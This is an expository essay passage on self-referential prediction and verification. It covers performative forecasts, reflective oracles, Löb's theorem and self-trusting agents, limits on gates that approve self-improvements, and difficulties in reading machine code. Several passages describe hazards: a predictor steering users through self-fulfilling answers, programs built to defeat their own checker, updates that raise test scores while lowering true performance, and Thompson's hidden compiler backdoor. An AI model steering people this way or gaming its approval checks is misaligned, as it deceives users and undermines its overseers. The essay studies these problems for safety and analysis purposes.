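Barrow is right about a single yes-or-no choice, as the contrary program shows. Allowing probabilities as predictions doesn't fix this. Suppose a contrary program deletes the file if p, the predicted probability of deletion, is below 0.5 and keeps it otherwise. The actual probability of deletion jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals p, so there is no fixed point. A large electorate is different if voters change their minds at different forecasts. The result then moves by one vote at a time, and some forecast comes within one vote's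 share of the truth. But if a million contrary voters all switch at 50%, the result jumps just as the program's does. So the theorem's usefulness depends on how people or programs actually respond, which we can only learn from evidence about them.

### Predictions that are true but not useful

A forecaster can partly get around a jump by choosing her predictions at random. Suppose she gives the contrary program a prediction of 49% in half of its runs and 51% in the other half. It deletes the file when it receives 49% and keeps it when it receives 51%. The average prediction is then 50%, which matches how often the program deletes the file. Someone who sorted the runs by the exact prediction would notice the pattern, but a test that treated 49% and 51% almost alike would find hardly any error.

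Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that efficient methods can learn randomised predictions that nearly pass every test in a chosen set, such as whether predictions are right on average within various groups. This holds however outcomes respond to the predictions, even with sudden jumps, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range.

Passing these tests doesn't make a prediction informative. Consider a program that usually conforms:

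r(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.

Its only fixed point is 0.5. A prediction of 50% is exactly right, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to back up the file. If the program receives "delete" instead, it deletes the file in 95% of runs, so that prediction is slightly too confident but far more useful. The usual measure of error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, is 0.25 for the 50% prediction and 0.05 for "delete". Perdomo constructed a more extreme case in which predictions pass every test of this kind and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

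"Delete" does better here because it makes the program's behaviour more regular. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning what would have happened anyway. Someone who improves her predictions by steering also partly chooses what the program does.

### Several predictions that would come true

A conforming program does what it predicts it will do, so "keep" and "delete" would both be correct predictions. Requiring the program to predict correctly therefore doesn't determine which one it makes. That depends on something else, such as the order in which the code tries the answers, a habit from training, or the preference of whoever designed the predictor.

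Palacio-Vera's model contains people he calls trackers, who do what they expect most others to do. His example is a bank run, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to. He found that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can make a correct prediction by announcing it publicly, even where she couldn't make a correct one privately.

Participants in an online discussion about an imagined prediction machine worried about who benefits when it can choose between self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a user asks how likely her digital records are to survive for a hundred years. The answer affects how much effort she puts into protecting them, and so whether they survive. She may neglect them and use paper if the probability is low, or look after them if it is high. One participant described a machine that picks the lowest self-fulfilling probability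 because the switch to paper increases demand for paperclips. The user could check its record and find no errors. Another participant argued that the machine needn't search for such answers deliberately. If people often do what it predicts, it can learn which predictions work well as suggestions, and their behaviour becomes more regular.

The cleaner with a saved list has the same freedom. It could save any list of files in the folder and then make the list true by deleting them, so its owner can't judge whether the list is a good one by how accurately the program follows it.

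### Choices that resist prediction

Philosophers came to this problem while debating free will. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that even a machine governed by classical physics can't completely predict its own future. One difficulty is that a complete self-description has to include the machine's latest state, which changes as the machine writes the description. He also gave a logical argument modelled on Kurt Gödel's proof that some statements can't be proved within a given system. Both arguments concern complete self-prediction, so they don't rule out the cleaner predicting which files it will delete.

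In 1960, Donald MacKay considered what happens when a person hears a prediction about her own choice. Suppose her brain is entirely mechanical, and an observer works out from its present state what she will do. If she comes to believe the prediction, her brain changes, and the prediction may no longer hold. The observer can allow for this and look for a prediction that would be true if she believed it. But she wouldn't be making a mistake by rejecting that prediction, because its truth depends on her accepting it. MacKay concluded that no prediction of her choice is binding on her whether or not she believes it.

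The response function gives a simple version of his point. Suppose that the program with r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p deletes the file in 90% of runs when it receives no prediction. A prediction of 90% is then true only if the observer keeps it secret, and a prediction of 56.25% is true only if the program receives it. The argument doesn't apply to a program that acts the same way whatever prediction it receives. For example, an agent whose code always makes it self-destruct under water will still do so after receiving a prediction that it will.

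Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that some choices are unpredictable even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret. He imagined a chooser who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about anything she could gain by choosing on the merits, as may happen in cards, business, love and war. She has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies. If it implies that she will choose option A, she works this out and chooses something else. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all.

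She could also pick at random, but with n options the predictor would still have a 1/n chance of being right. If she instead reproduces the prediction and chooses a different option, that chance falls to zero. The advantage over picking at random shrinks as the number of options grows, from 1/2 with two options to 1/100 with a hundred.

A third person might still predict her correctly, as an outsider can with the contrary program. Scriven replied that this prediction also fails if she is equally determined to prove the third person wrong and knows what he knows. But Scriven conceded that if she has n options, she can defeat at most n − 1 predictors.

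Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument relies on a hidden premise. It assumes that the predictor can finish the calculation needed to predict the chooser, and that the chooser can also finish reproducing that calculation. But the more either one calculates, the more the other has to work through. If each has to simulate the other step by step and then do a little more, each needs more steps than the other, which is impossible.

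So either the chooser doesn't finish, and the predictor can succeed, or the predictor doesn't finish and has only a guess. Lewis and Richardson accepted that for every predictor there is some chooser he can't predict, but they denied that Scriven had found a chooser whom no predictor could predict. They also considered giving the chooser unlimited time, but against an equally unlimited predictor she would have to calculate forever, and they didn't accept that this is possible even in principle.

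I think this reply works against a chooser who has to reconstruct the prediction, but it doesn't help a predictor who tells the chooser his prediction. The contrary program needs only one line of code to do the opposite of the prediction it receives, however much calculation went into it.

More recent philosophical work on this case distinguishes an external predictor from an embedded one. An observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict everything in it, because nothing inside can react to the prediction. If the predictor is inside the universe, the things it predicts may be able to react. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for determinism or for whether deterministic systems are predictable. For programs, the practical difference is whether the prediction can reach the program before it acts.

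### Predicting a choice while making it

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether a person can predict her own choice while she is still making it. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a theory of rational decision shouldn't assign probabilities to the options a person is deciding between. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, she can't predict which option she will choose while she still treats those options as open.

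One argument for the thesis uses bets. A common way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to ask what odds she would accept on it. But if she can win $100 by betting that she will keep a file, the bet gives her a reason to keep it. The odds she accepts then reflect what she has decided to do to win, rather than what she previously believed she would choose.

James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have all criticised the thesis. A natural reply to the betting argument is that a bet that changes a chooser's belief about her action is a bad way to measure that belief, but she still had the belief. People also seem to combine prediction and deliberation in ordinary life. Lloyd could have been nearly certain that he would order the chile rellenos and still have read the menu to see whether anything looked better. Joyce goes further by allowing a chooser's beliefs about her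 action to change as she deliberates and to play a part in her decision.

I think the critics have the better case about programs. A program can store an estimate of its next action and revise it while comparing the options. Levi's slogan is more plausible as a warning that an early estimate may no longer hold after deliberation.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, showed how predictions can remain consistent even when programs use them to do the opposite. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to settle by itself. Their oracle takes a program M and a probability p, and answers whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult the same oracle. For programs that are certain to stop and return 0 or 1, the rules are:

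- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1 (yes).
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers 0 (no).
- If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The third rule prevents a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer 1 and the program would always return 0. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer 0 and the program would always return 1. Both cases are impossible, so the probability must be exactly 0.5. The oracle answers 1 half the time, and the program returns 1 the other half.

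Randomising fills in the jump in the response function. The program still does the opposite of each answer, but the oracle now gives the two answers in the proportion that makes the overall probability consistent. If the program used a threshold of 0.4 instead, the oracle would answer 1 in 60% of cases, and the program would return 1 in the other 40%. Fallenstein and colleagues used a more general fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can do this for all such programs at once.

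The drawback is that the oracle can't reveal which action will follow. Someone who asks about the first program with thresholds of 0.49 and 0.51 gets a definite yes and a definite no, so she learns that the probability is close to 0.5 but not what the next run will return.

Fallenstein and colleagues designed the oracle for games between programs that reason about each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic and could predict each other perfectly, whoever was about to lose would switch, so no pair of choices would be stable. With a reflective oracle, each program chooses heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

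Games can also have several true predictions, because many have several equilibria. Suppose two programs each win a dollar if they choose the same side of a road. It is an equilibrium for both to choose left or for both to choose right. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for every equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that leads the programs to it, so consistency alone doesn't determine which side they will choose.

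No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle that always answers in finite time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach with strategies that are limit-computable, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer but may never be able to tell that it has settled. Someone waiting to approve a deletion can't use such an answer. The oracle is still useful because it shows that self-reference and consistent prediction are compatible once chance is allowed.

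### Forbidding the feedback

Another response is to stop a program from using predictions about itself. In 2026 a contributor to an online forum proposed treating the following pattern as a programming error:

current run → prediction about that run → control of that run

Under the proposal, a prediction about whether a run will stop is a special kind of value that the program can't pass around like ordinary data. A checker records where each prediction came from and which run used it, and rejects the program if these links form a loop. The checker would therefore reject the program that does the opposite of whatever is predicted about its stopping, because it contains such a loop.

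The contributor also gave a counterexample to any stronger reading of the idea. For any program e, a second program can simulate e running on e's own text, stopping if the simulation stops and otherwise running forever. The second program never uses a predictor, so it contains no feedback loop. But a method that could determine, for every e, whether the second program stops would solve the halting problem, so the question is undecidable even without feedback.

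The contributor raised the objection that the proposal only renames the problem, since a rule banning the programs that produce these contradictions will of course remove them. He answered that the distinction still reflects a real difference. A better proof method may settle, for more programs, whether they stop, but it doesn't change whether a given program contains a loop. He conceded that existing theories of information flow may already cover this under another name.

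That answer is reasonable, but a loop doesn't always produce a contradiction. A conforming program has the same loop as a contrary one, and every prediction it receives comes true. The ban is therefore broader than logic requires, and makes more sense as a cautious design rule. For agents, the contributor suggested that a supervisor may watch a run, but a separate controller should decide whether to stop it or start another. A later run may use what the supervisor learned from an earlier one. The checker can find loops only among the connections that someone has described to it, and an agent that passes the check may still run forever or delete the wrong file.

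## Can a program prove that its own later reasoning will be right?

A program can prove many particular facts about its later behaviour. But if its proof system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, the program can't use that system to prove that everything it will ever prove is true. This matters for programs that act on their own conclusions. Suppose a new version of the file cleaner deletes a file only after proving that the deletion is safe. Before leaving it unattended, the owner would like assurance that whatever the cleaner proves next month will be true. The cleaner can't prove this using the same rules it will use then.

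### What a proof system can prove about itself

A formal system T has starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. T proves a statement P if P follows from the axioms by these rules. A computer can check a proposed proof line by line, and a system with enough arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs. Let □P stand for "T proves P", → for "if ... then", and ¬ for "not".

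T is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, covers any system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list:

If T is consistent, T does not prove ¬□(0 = 1).

A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Such a proof wouldn't be very reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

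Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this statement only when it also proves P. This may be surprising, since the statement only expresses confidence in T's own proofs. Gödel's theorem follows by taking P to be 0 = 1. The statement then amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so T can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

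Löb's proof uses three facts about provability. If T proves A, then T also proves □A. T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. And T proves □A → □□A. The proof also needs a self-referring sentence L, which T proves equivalent to □L → P. Gödel's methods provide one, much as Kleene's theorem provides a program with its own text. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. The argument then runs inside T:

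1. Suppose □L. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, it follows that □(□L → P).
2. It also follows from □L that □□L.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give □P.
4. By assumption □P → P, so P is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
6. T therefore proves □L, and by step 5 it proves P.

Löb's argument also applies to some standard theories of knowledge, where □ means "the agent knows". Many of these theories assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this about itself. If such a theory also allows self-referring sentences, Löb's argument implies that the agent knows every statement, including contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds this problem in several widely used logics of knowledge and belief and proposes two weaker logics that avoid it.

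### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also make an agent choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. In outline, the code is:

```
def universe():
    return agent()      # the payoff is the bill taken

def agent():
    search for proofs of statements of the form
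        "if agent() = 5 then universe() = x, and
         if agent() = 10 then universe() = y"
    if a proof is found with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The numbers x and y can be 0, 5 or 10, and the search ends after a long but fixed time. The agent ought to take the ten, since no sensible reasoning would show that the five pays more. But consider the statement S, "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0":

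1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for the search to find.
2. The agent then finds a proof with x > y, so it takes the five.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the ten. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of S is also true.
5. Therefore S is true if T proves it. T can carry out this reasoning from the code, so T proves □S → S.
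6. By Löb's theorem, T proves S. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

(Because the search has a time limit, the exact argument uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the limit has to be long enough.)

The proof contains no false step. The agent does get $5, and the claim about the $10 is true only because the agent never takes it. More thinking won't correct the mistake, since the proof remains valid. The agent can even correctly predict that it will take the $5, as in a self-fulfilling forecast, but the choice is still bad.

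The problem comes from an assumption in step 4. The agent answers "what would happen if I took the ten?" with a logical "if ... then" statement, which is true whenever its first part is false, regardless of its second part. An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. To work out what to expect after taking the ten, it divides by the probability that it will take the ten, which is zero if it is certain that it won't.

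One proposed repair no longer treats the ten as the default. The agent searches proofs from shortest to longest until one gives the payoffs of both actions, then takes the better action. In this simple universe, it finds the correct payoffs first and takes the ten. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that in an equivalent universe whose payoffs are harder to work out, the shortest such proof may again be misleading, like the proof of S.

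Another repair gives the agent some uncertainty about its own action, so that it no longer divides by zero, but its expectations can still be unreasonable. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things too. If that expectation is why it always goes left, it never learns what the right-hand path is like.

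The agent could instead sometimes try each action at moments it can't predict, and learn from experience that the ten pays more. But an action can have different consequences as a rare surprise than as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might not count against the applicant, but a policy of stealing would.

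None of this is difficult for a programmer outside the problem. She can replace the call to `agent()` with 5, then with 10, and compare the results, because the code marks where the choice enters. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its environment has to find that place for itself, and there may be several if the environment contains copies of the agent or programs that predict it. In most existing software, though, the programmer has already marked the place.

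### Approving a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied programs that build very similar successors, which build further successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In a simplified version, a program acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. To approve the successor, it needs to prove that the successor's actions will be safe:

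1. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor takes an action b only if □safe(b), meaning that T proves b safe.
2. To conclude that b really is safe, it needs □safe(b) → safe(b).
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe.

So the old program would have to prove that each action the successor might take is safe, which is the work it was supposed to delegate. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, and it applies even if the successor is the same program tomorrow.

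Despite this obstacle, one program can check another's finished proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a response to the tiling paper from 2013, explains that approving one action requires accepting only one judgement, whereas delegating requires accepting in advance every judgement the successor might make. The old program could therefore stay on and check each proof before the successor acts, but then it couldn't hand over completely.

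A program could also use a stronger system than its successor. If we add to T an axiom that T's safety proofs are always right, a program using the enlarged system can approve a successor that uses T. The successor then needs a still weaker system for its own successor. A program that starts with ten extra layers can approve ten generations, which may be enough if someone knows in advance how many there will be. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, each agent can justify starting the next one, and all have at least a fixed minimum of deductive power.

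A program can often avoid the Löbian obstacle, which concerns trust in a successor's proofs, by showing that the successor is safe without relying on those proofs. If every deletion passes through a routine that can't be changed and that spares protected files, as in the cleaner that learns, the old cleaner can prove from the code that its successor won't delete the thesis, however badly the successor reasons about the other files.

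*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proof should be the standard. It argues that outside pure mathematics, an agent has to assume some probability that its observations and memories are correct, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. It also notes that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic. The objection is strong for a claim such as "a backup exists on the server", which depends on disks and networks. It is weaker for a claim about what a piece of code does with a given input, which is close to pure mathematics if the machine runs the code correctly.

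In practice, the approval usually comes from a set of tests or a model that scores proposed updates. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) showed that no automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can accept exactly the updates that improve a program, because an update can act like the contrary program, failing if the gate accepts it and working if the gate rejects it. They concede that this result is close to Rice's theorem, but they also proved two extensions. The gate's task remains impossible even if it can choose verdicts partly at random and be wrong up to a third of the time. It is also impossible to build a gate that only has to find one improvement in an endless list of proposals whenever the list contains one.

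The guarantee holds again if the gate scores updates using a test with a time limit and considers a fixed number of proposals. It can then run every test and pick an update that improves the score, if there is one. But the test score may not measure what the owner cares about. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the program's true performance.

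### Trusting a reasoner without predicting it

A program that could foresee every conclusion its successor would reach would gain little by building it. In their 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares considered how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Demski and Garrabrant describe the aim as trusting a future self to use its intelligence to pursue the present self's goals, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. They compare this to planning a route to a new city without planning every step. Similarly, a beginner can be sure that a strong chess program will beat her, although she can't predict its moves.

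An agent can trust its later reasoning without predicting each later action, but it needs a reason to think that all of those actions will have some property, such as being safe or serving its goal. The Löbian obstacle rules out the simplest reason, which is that the later self will have proved that they do.

Trusting the later self without a good reason also causes problems. In the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button on some day, and it doesn't matter which. It may wait if it is convinced that a later version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's will either press the button or have good grounds for waiting, so it waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button. Each version is wrong to believe that the button will get pressed, even though their beliefs are consistent with one another.

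Later researchers tried to avoid Löb's theorem by using probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) built on this to prove that certain agents have no reason to modify themselves. These agents choose whatever they believe leads to the best result on average.

A simple proof shows that self-modification can't be strictly better for an agent that decides at the start how it will respond to every possible situation. The proof assumes that results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan then produces the same behaviour without it. But this agent does all its thinking in advance, so it never has to trust later reasoning.

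In a more relevant version, the agent knows what rule its later self will use to choose actions, but not which actions the rule will select. The proof then needs the stronger assumptions that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent already has a good estimate of the value of its best later action. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They think this assumption almost violates their original aim.

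Even without these assumptions, such a theorem would show only that the agent would not choose to change itself. An agent with a harmful goal could just as well leave its later reasoning unchanged.

### Logical induction

A probabilistic reasoner can have a form of self-trust without assuming it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what other programs will output, and revises them each day as it works out more proofs. We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The program is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a program exists.

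Their self-trust theorem relates the program's present probabilities to its later ones. Let s(n) be a statement that the program considers on day n, chosen by some efficient procedure. Let P_n be the program's probabilities on day n, and let m be a later day, which may also depend on n. Then, roughly,

P_n(s(n), given that P_m(s(n)) is above p) ≳ p.

Suppose the cleaner is a logical inductor estimating the probability that a certain calculation will ever finish. Assuming that it will put this probability above 90% next month, it should already put it at about 90% or higher, even without knowing what reasoning will lead it there. The exact theorem replaces "is above p" with a quantity that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p. Without this smoothing, a self-referring statement could be built around the jump at p to break the rule, much as the contrary program is built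 to defeat predictions.

The inductor also partly avoids the limit set by Gödel's second theorem. If T is consistent, the inductor becomes more and more confident that T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a million symbols, or shorter than any limit a program can calculate from the day's number. But it never becomes certain that T is consistent.

All these guarantees apply in the limit. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the theorem doesn't bound the shortfall on a particular day. If someone replaced the program's probabilities for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader could make only a limited profit on those days. Demski and colleagues write that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". The owner therefore can't learn from the theorem whether to trust the cleaner's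 probabilities today, or how long to wait until she can. The general algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

### An accurate checker and the people who trust it

Someone outside a program can sometimes prove what the program itself can't. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which they presented at the FORC conference in 2026, turned this into a theorem about AI systems. They use three definitions:

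- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may also answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

They proved that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In the simplest case, a system A receives a program and answers "always stops", "doesn't always stop" or "don't know". A itself uses no chance and always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a program much like the one in the halting proof:

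```
def defeat_A():
    if A(text of defeat_A) == "always stops":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If A is accurate, it never answers "always stops", because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore reaches its last line and stops, so A can't correctly answer "doesn't always stop" either and has to answer "don't know". But anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this argument to prove that the program stops.

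This person has the same advantage as the outsider who predicts the contrary program, because the program never uses her answer. If A used the same proof to answer "always stops", that would make the program loop forever.

The full proof also covers systems that use chance or may run forever. In that version, the program receives another program and a supposed record of A's work on it. If it finds that the record is genuine and ends with "always stops", it runs the other program and returns the result with "Not" added in front. Suppose a genuine record showed A answering "always stops" about this very program. Given its own text and that record, the program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. A therefore has no chance of giving that answer.

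The problem remains even with a time limit. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that calls A to check whether the program will run for more than a given number of steps, and stops at once if A answers yes. A can therefore answer correctly only by taking nearly that many steps itself. Someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop within the limit. The result also holds for whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always finishes and doesn't enter such a state itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also considered systems that only have to give probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones. They proved that for each such system that always finishes, there is a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 but for which the system has to answer "don't know".

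The definitions make the theorem easy to prove, but they also limit what it implies. Trust here is only an assumption, whatever evidence supports it. If people trust an inaccurate system, their proof can fail. For example, A might wrongly answer "always stops", and the program would then loop forever even though they were sure it would stop.

The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, since a single unsolved problem is enough to fail it, and human beings would fail it too. Suppose a program could ask Alice, a careful programmer, whether it will stop, and then do the opposite. Alice couldn't answer correctly, but Bob, who trusts her, could work out that the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't aim to show that human reasoning is strictly superior, unlike John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that machines can't match human mathematical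 insight.

Panigrahy and Sharan also acknowledge that the result concerns the worst case, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Developers could train a new version of A to handle `defeat_A`, but someone could then write a similar program that consults the new version. This construction doesn't apply to ordinary programs, which don't consult the system checking them. More speculatively, Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs that call their own checker may become plausible as AI systems take on more general tasks. For example, a company might ask a language model to review software that calls the same model. If the software did the opposite of what the model predicted, "don't know" would be the right answer, and a human reviewer could settle the question.

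## Why is it hard to tell what machine instructions will do by reading them?

Machine code is what the processor actually executes, so it might seem the best place to find out what a program will do. But even a few bytes can have several meanings. Here are six, written in hexadecimal (base 16), for the x86 processors found in many personal computers:

```
B8 05 00 00 00 C3
```

The meaning of the six bytes B8 05 00 00 00 C3 depends on where the processor starts reading. If it starts at the first byte, it reads two instructions. B8 means "put the number in the next four bytes into a register", a small storage slot inside the processor, and that number is 5. C3 means "return to the code that called this". If it starts at the second byte, it reads a single instruction that adds 3,271,557,120 to the register, because 05 means "add" and C3 is now part of the number. If it starts at the third byte,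 it reads two smaller additions. The bytes might also be data, such as part of a picture or a table of prices.

Someone who has only the file must work out which addresses the processor will reach. The processor doesn't have to, because it always has the address of its next instruction.

### Why source code may not be enough

Source code is much easier to read. The file cleaner's source might compare `age_in_days` with 30. After compilation, the name is usually gone, and the instruction just compares a register with a number. But software companies often don't publish their source code, and when they do, the compiled program may not match it.

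In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a C compiler that he had altered to put a secret password into Unix's login program. A second alteration made the compiler detect its own source code and reinsert both alterations whenever someone recompiled it, so he could delete them from the source. Anyone who then read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong, but the compiled login program would still accept his password.

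Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they have no reason to trust. He added that someone could plant the same kind of alteration in a lower-level program, or in the processor's built-in microcode, where it would be even harder to find. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, suggested defending against this by writing a new login program and compiler so different from the originals that the hidden code doesn't recognise them. He admitted that an attacker who knew how the new versions differed could probably adapt.

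### Separating code from data

*Static Disassembly and Code Analysis* (Vigna, 2007) divides judging an unknown program into two steps. The first is disassembly, which turns the bytes into a list of instructions. The second is working out what those instructions do.

A simple disassembler starts at the beginning of the code and reads one instruction after another. If the compiler has placed data among the instructions, the disassembler reads the data as instructions and may then start reading the next real instruction at the wrong byte. A more careful disassembler starts where the program starts and follows every jump, so it skips data that the program never jumps into. But it misses any code whose address it can't determine.

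No disassembler can separate code from data correctly in every program. Suppose that `trap`, the program from the proof of Rice's theorem, simulates another program and then jumps to the six bytes above instead of deleting a file, and that it can't reach those bytes in any other way. The bytes are then code exactly when the simulated program stops, so a method that always classified them correctly would solve the halting problem. Programmers usually credit this result to Horspool and Marovac's *An approach to the problem of detranslation of computer programs* (1980).

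In practice, disassemblers do much better on the programs that people ordinarily use. Some good evidence for this comes from *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, a 2007 project mainly intended to make programs harder to read. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda built a tool that inserted new instructions into finished programs without using their source code. Inserting instructions moves everything after them, so the tool had to find the existing instructions and correct the addresses in them. When it confused code with data, the altered program usually crashed soon after starting.

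They altered 774 Linux programs, and 11 of them crashed. In a separate test of 93 standard Linux utilities, the altered versions passed all 210 checks in the package's own test script. They also tried 13 Windows programs and found problems in two. One was the calculator, which gave correct answers but crashed when someone divided by zero, because the tool had missed an address in the error-handling code. A disassembly can therefore be good enough for nearly everything a program does and still contain a mistake that appears only in a rare situation.

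### Computed jumps and changing code

Some jump instructions contain a fixed destination, while others go to whatever address a register holds at the time. Compilers use these computed jumps for ordinary purposes, such as running one of twenty routines depending on which menu item the user picks. To list the possible destinations, a reader has to know every value the register could hold, and those values may depend on calculations elsewhere in the program. Keppel (1996) wrote in a newsgroup post that deciding whether a given instruction is the target of a branch requires something like a solution to the halting problem, though he noted that many techniques give approximate answers.

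A program may also be self-modifying, meaning that it changes its own instructions as it runs. Suppose an earlier part of the program writes 09 over the second of the six bytes. The routine then returns 9, but anyone who read only the original file would predict 5.

More commonly, a program carries its real code in compressed or encrypted form and unpacks it into memory when it starts. A reader of the file sees a short unpacking routine followed by what looks like random data. She can recover the hidden code by running or imitating the routine, but that code may contain another unpacking routine. Roundy and Miller report in *Hybrid Analysis and Control of Malware* that unpacking, overwriting code and hiding the destinations of jumps are the techniques malware authors use most to resist analysis. Honest programs also generate code. A web browser, for example, translates the scripts on a page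 into machine code while the page is open.

It is even harder to predict what code will do if the program downloads it while running, because the reader doesn't have it. If the cleaner fetches its deletion rules from a server as executable code, the server's owner can change them after the reader has finished. She may still be able to tell from the file that the cleaner downloads and runs code, which could be reason enough not to install it.

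### How paths multiply

Even if the reader has a complete and correct list of instructions that never changes, she still has to deal with branches, the points where a program goes one way or another depending on a test. If a program passes through n branches and the outcome of each is independent of the others, it can take 2^n different paths. The table shows how long it would take to examine them all at a million paths a second.

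| Branches | Possible paths | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | about 13 days |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 585,000 years |

This growth is known as path explosion. Even a short program can have this problem, because a loop can pass through the same branch many times. The file cleaner has a few lines of code, but in a folder of 64 files it makes 64 separate decisions to delete or keep, so there are 2^64 possible outcomes.

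Doing two things at once also increases the number of ways a program can run, because the processor can mix the two sequences of instructions in different orders. Two sequences of only 20 instructions each can run in about 1.4 × 10^11 orders. Most of these orders usually give the same result, but a fault may appear in only a few of them.

Some questions about a program are easy to answer even when it has a large number of paths. If the cleaner checks that a file's name ends in .tmp immediately before each deletion, none of its 2^64 paths deletes thesis.doc, and a reader can see this without following any of them to the end. Path explosion mainly affects questions whose answer depends on the combination of branches taken, such as whether some unusual series of choices leaves a variable holding the wrong file name. The true number of paths may also be smaller than 2^n, because tests can depend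 on each other. Two tests of the same unchanged condition allow two paths rather than four, but the reader has to notice that the condition is the same.

### What the file leaves out

Even a perfect reading of the instructions gives only conditional answers, such as "if the server replies yes, the program deletes the file". There may also be too many possible inputs to try them all, since a single eight-byte number has 2^64 possible values.

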